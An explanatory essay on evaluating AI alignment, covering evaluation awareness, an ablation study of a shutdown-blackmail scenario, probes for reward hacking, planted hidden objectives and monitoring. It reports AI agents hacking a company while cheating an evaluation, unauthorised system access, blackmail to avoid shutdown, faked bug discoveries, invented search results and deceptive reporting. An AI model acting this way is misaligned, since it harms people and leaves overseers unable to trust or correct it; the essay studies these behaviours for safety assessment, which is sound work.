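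Tasks with tools show what a model does when its choices have effects. They can also reveal conduct that nobody would have thought to ask about. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for ways to get away with cheating on an evaluation. An interviewer might have asked the agents whether they would cheat, but probably not whether they would hack another company.

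More realistic tests can be more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models reached the internet because an outside organisation had misconfigured its test environment. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

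The developers had removed the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests, so the incidents don't show how often the ordinary versions would do the same. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A simulated ward avoids such risks, but the model may detect that no patients are involved if the simulation is unconvincing.

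### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, could also explain A's results. Instructions that dwell on trust and honesty look like an ethics test. A might therefore report more honestly when it suspects a test than when the task looks like routine work.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-space study, tested how much this recognition affects behavior. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play an email assistant in a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. The assistant could try to prevent this by threatening to expose the affair.

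Before the model wrote anything, the researchers used the Jacobian lens to see which words its internal activity favoured. These included "leverage" and "blackmail" as it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it reached the shutdown announcement. But the lens had already shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognised the story as artificial.

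The researchers then listed words that clearly indicated this recognition, such as "fictional", "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark". They suppressed the activity patterns for these words at every token, in the layers where the J-space operates. They ran six versions of the story 30 times each, with and without this ablation.

| Result | Ordinary model | Signs of evaluation awareness suppressed |
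|---|---|---|
| Wrote in its reasoning that the story was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The difference in blackmail rates is unlikely to be due to chance, since 0 in 180 would be surprising if the true rate were much above 1.7%. But the runs came from only six closely related stories, so the 7% rate after ablation does not reliably predict what the model would do in other situations.

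In most runs with ablation, the model still refused to blackmail the executive. It often gave an ethical reason, such as "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation". Its good conduct therefore didn't depend entirely on recognising a test.

A model can also suspect a test without writing that it does. During Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to translate the model's internal activity into text and found signs of evaluation awareness that the model had not expressed. The 71% and 3% in the blackmail experiment are based only on what the model wrote, so it may have had some suspicion in the other runs too.

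### Did the ablation reveal a disposition or create one?

We could conclude that Sonnet 4.5 was already disposed to blackmail people and that its suspicion had stopped it. In support, the ablated model reasoned coherently about the shutdown as a real threat, and in some runs it decided blackmail was its only option. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also notes that some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail in the same scenario without any ablation.

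The words that appeared before the ablation, such as "leverage" and "blackmail", are weaker evidence. They show that the model recognised the opportunity for blackmail, but not that it was inclined to take it. Someone who would never attempt blackmail might still think of it when reading those emails.

The ablation might instead have produced conduct that the intact model would never show. Surgery made EVR unreliable by removing something his good judgement had depended on, rather than by exposing unreliability that was already there. Suppressing patterns in a language model could likewise damage the processes that normally lead it to refuse.

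This is a serious possibility because the chosen patterns, such as the one for "fake", don't relate only to tests. In another case that Gurnee and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared in its J-space as it made that decision. If Sonnet 4.5 uses the pattern in a similar way, suppressing it might also make the model worse at recognising its own dishonesty. "Fictional" also appears when Claude plays a character other than itself.

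Further experiments could help to decide between these explanations:

- Suppress an equal number of unrelated patterns. If blackmail became just as common, the cause would probably be general disruption.
- Suppress only words that refer specifically to tests, such as "benchmark", and leave "fake" alone.
- Write a story that the intact model finds believable, so that the signs of evaluation awareness never appear. If the model then attempted blackmail at a similar rate, the ablation would probably have revealed how it behaves when it isn't suspicious.
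- Strengthen the signs of evaluation awareness in a model that does attempt blackmail, and check whether the attempts become rarer.

The believable story would be the most useful of these, because it would change the model's beliefs without damaging the network. It is also the hardest to produce. A capable model may notice small inconsistencies, and assessors can't be sure the lens would detect every form of suspicion.

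Even if the ablation did reveal a disposition, it would show only that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes attempts blackmail in this kind of situation when it doesn't suspect a test, not that it has a lasting goal of surviving. To test for that goal, an assessor could vary whether blackmail would prevent the shutdown. A model that was trying to survive should attempt blackmail less often when it knew the threat couldn't work.

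### Reading intentions from internal activity

Internal readings can change how an assessor interprets a model's conduct. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated assessor gave it made-up search results reporting that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model ignored them and instead invented good news about interpretability progress. Judged by its reply alone, it might have seemed to be hiding bad news about its developer. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, which suggests that it thought someone was trying to manipulate it with false information. This explains why it left the results out, but not why it invented others.

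Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can also provide a warning while the model is acting. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it. On the simulated ward, a probe might show whether B's internal activity changes when B leaves out a late dose, and whether the same change occurs when B miscounts by accident.

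A reading that finds nothing wrong is much less informative than one that finds a problem. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda's view that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". The lens can miss ideas, and some misconduct may bypass the J-space. The assessor could therefore reject a model on strong evidence from its internal activity, but shouldn't approve one merely because the lens showed nothing suspicious.

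### Practising on a planted goal

Assessors usually can't check their conclusions because nobody knows what the model is really pursuing. Researchers can get around this by training a goal into a model and asking other people to find it.

During post-training, developers often score a language model's answers with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will rate highly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. The model also began to exploit flaws it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models as well as a set of habits.

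Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity and trying to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, didn't find it. This suggests that outside assessors may miss a goal that they could find with more access, although one team's failure can't show that conversation is never enough.

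The Jacobian lens also detected signs of planted objectives. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias". Another model's training had led it to write subtly sabotaged code. The lens showed "secretly" and "deliberately" at the start of that model's responses to ordinary coding requests, even when the code looked unremarkable. These words didn't appear in an unmodified model.

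Researchers can plant a goal in a model and measure how often a method finds it. They should also test models with no planted goal, since an investigator who always reports a hidden motive would otherwise get a perfect score. Even then, planted goals may be easier to find than goals that develop during ordinary training. Researchers often plant a goal by training the model on many documents about a single theme, which could leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually over months of varied training.

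### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers already base some decisions on how models behave in tests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked it to do without asking for further directions.

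According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected the cancelled model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at completing tasks without human help. This independence makes the lying, cheating and app access more serious, because a model that works alone for hours has more chances to exceed its instructions, and its own reports may be the main record of what it did.

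The tests gave OpenAI enough reason to withhold the model, but to decide how to fix it, the developers would need to know why it deceived people. A crossed test could help them find out. If the model deceived people much less when it was rewarded equally for honestly reporting a failure and for claiming success, the incentives would be a likely cause. If the deception continued, the developers might check whether the model habitually wrote confident progress reports or failed to keep track of what it had done.

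### How far does a good result carry?

A model that passes all four versions of the ward task might still behave differently in a bank, because alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An assessment therefore has to include the kinds of work the model will do, and the developer needs to test the model again after adding new tools or responsibilities.

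Some training carries over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used during development, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

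These findings are compatible with Lindsey's warning because the new tests still measured problems that the researchers had identified in advance and could score with existing benchmarks. A training method might reduce deception on several such tests without affecting misconduct that nobody has thought to measure.

Developers can also monitor a model after release, but they have less to read as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

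This makes monitoring a model's internal activity more valuable, and Anthropic already uses such monitors in its products. But Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The hospital would still need ordinary protections, such as an independent record of when each patient received a dose.

### When words are most of the conduct

Verbal tests remain useful for assistants that act mainly through words. If a nurse asks a model whether a patient can take two drugs together, the model's answer is the behavior that matters. The hospital can test the model on realistic questions from nurses and have pharmacists check its advice. This gives much better evidence than asking the model whether it values patient safety, although both tests are verbal.

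An assessor can use the crossed design here too. Half the questions might mention the importance of safety, while the rest only ask about the drugs. In half of each group, the nurse could make clear that she wants permission to go ahead. If the advice changed with her preference, the hospital would have found a dangerous form of sycophancy without giving the model any tools.

There is also evidence that what a model is ready to say can influence what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. Its conduct improved even when nobody interrupted, though they hadn't trained it to behave differently then. After this training, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space while it worked, and suppressing the patterns for those words removed most of the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues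 also improved a model's conduct by training it to give good ethical advice.

These results support using verbal tests to help judge whether training is working. But once developers train a model on a set of questions about its principles, good answers to those questions are weaker evidence of its priorities, because the training would produce good answers even if the model's behavior had not changed. The assessor would need questions the model wasn't trained on, and some tasks that don't ask about its principles.

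Other evidence matters more as the assistant gets more power. A pharmacist can check written advice before a nurse acts on it. If the model places the orders itself, a mistake or a shortcut may affect a patient before anyone reads what the model wrote.
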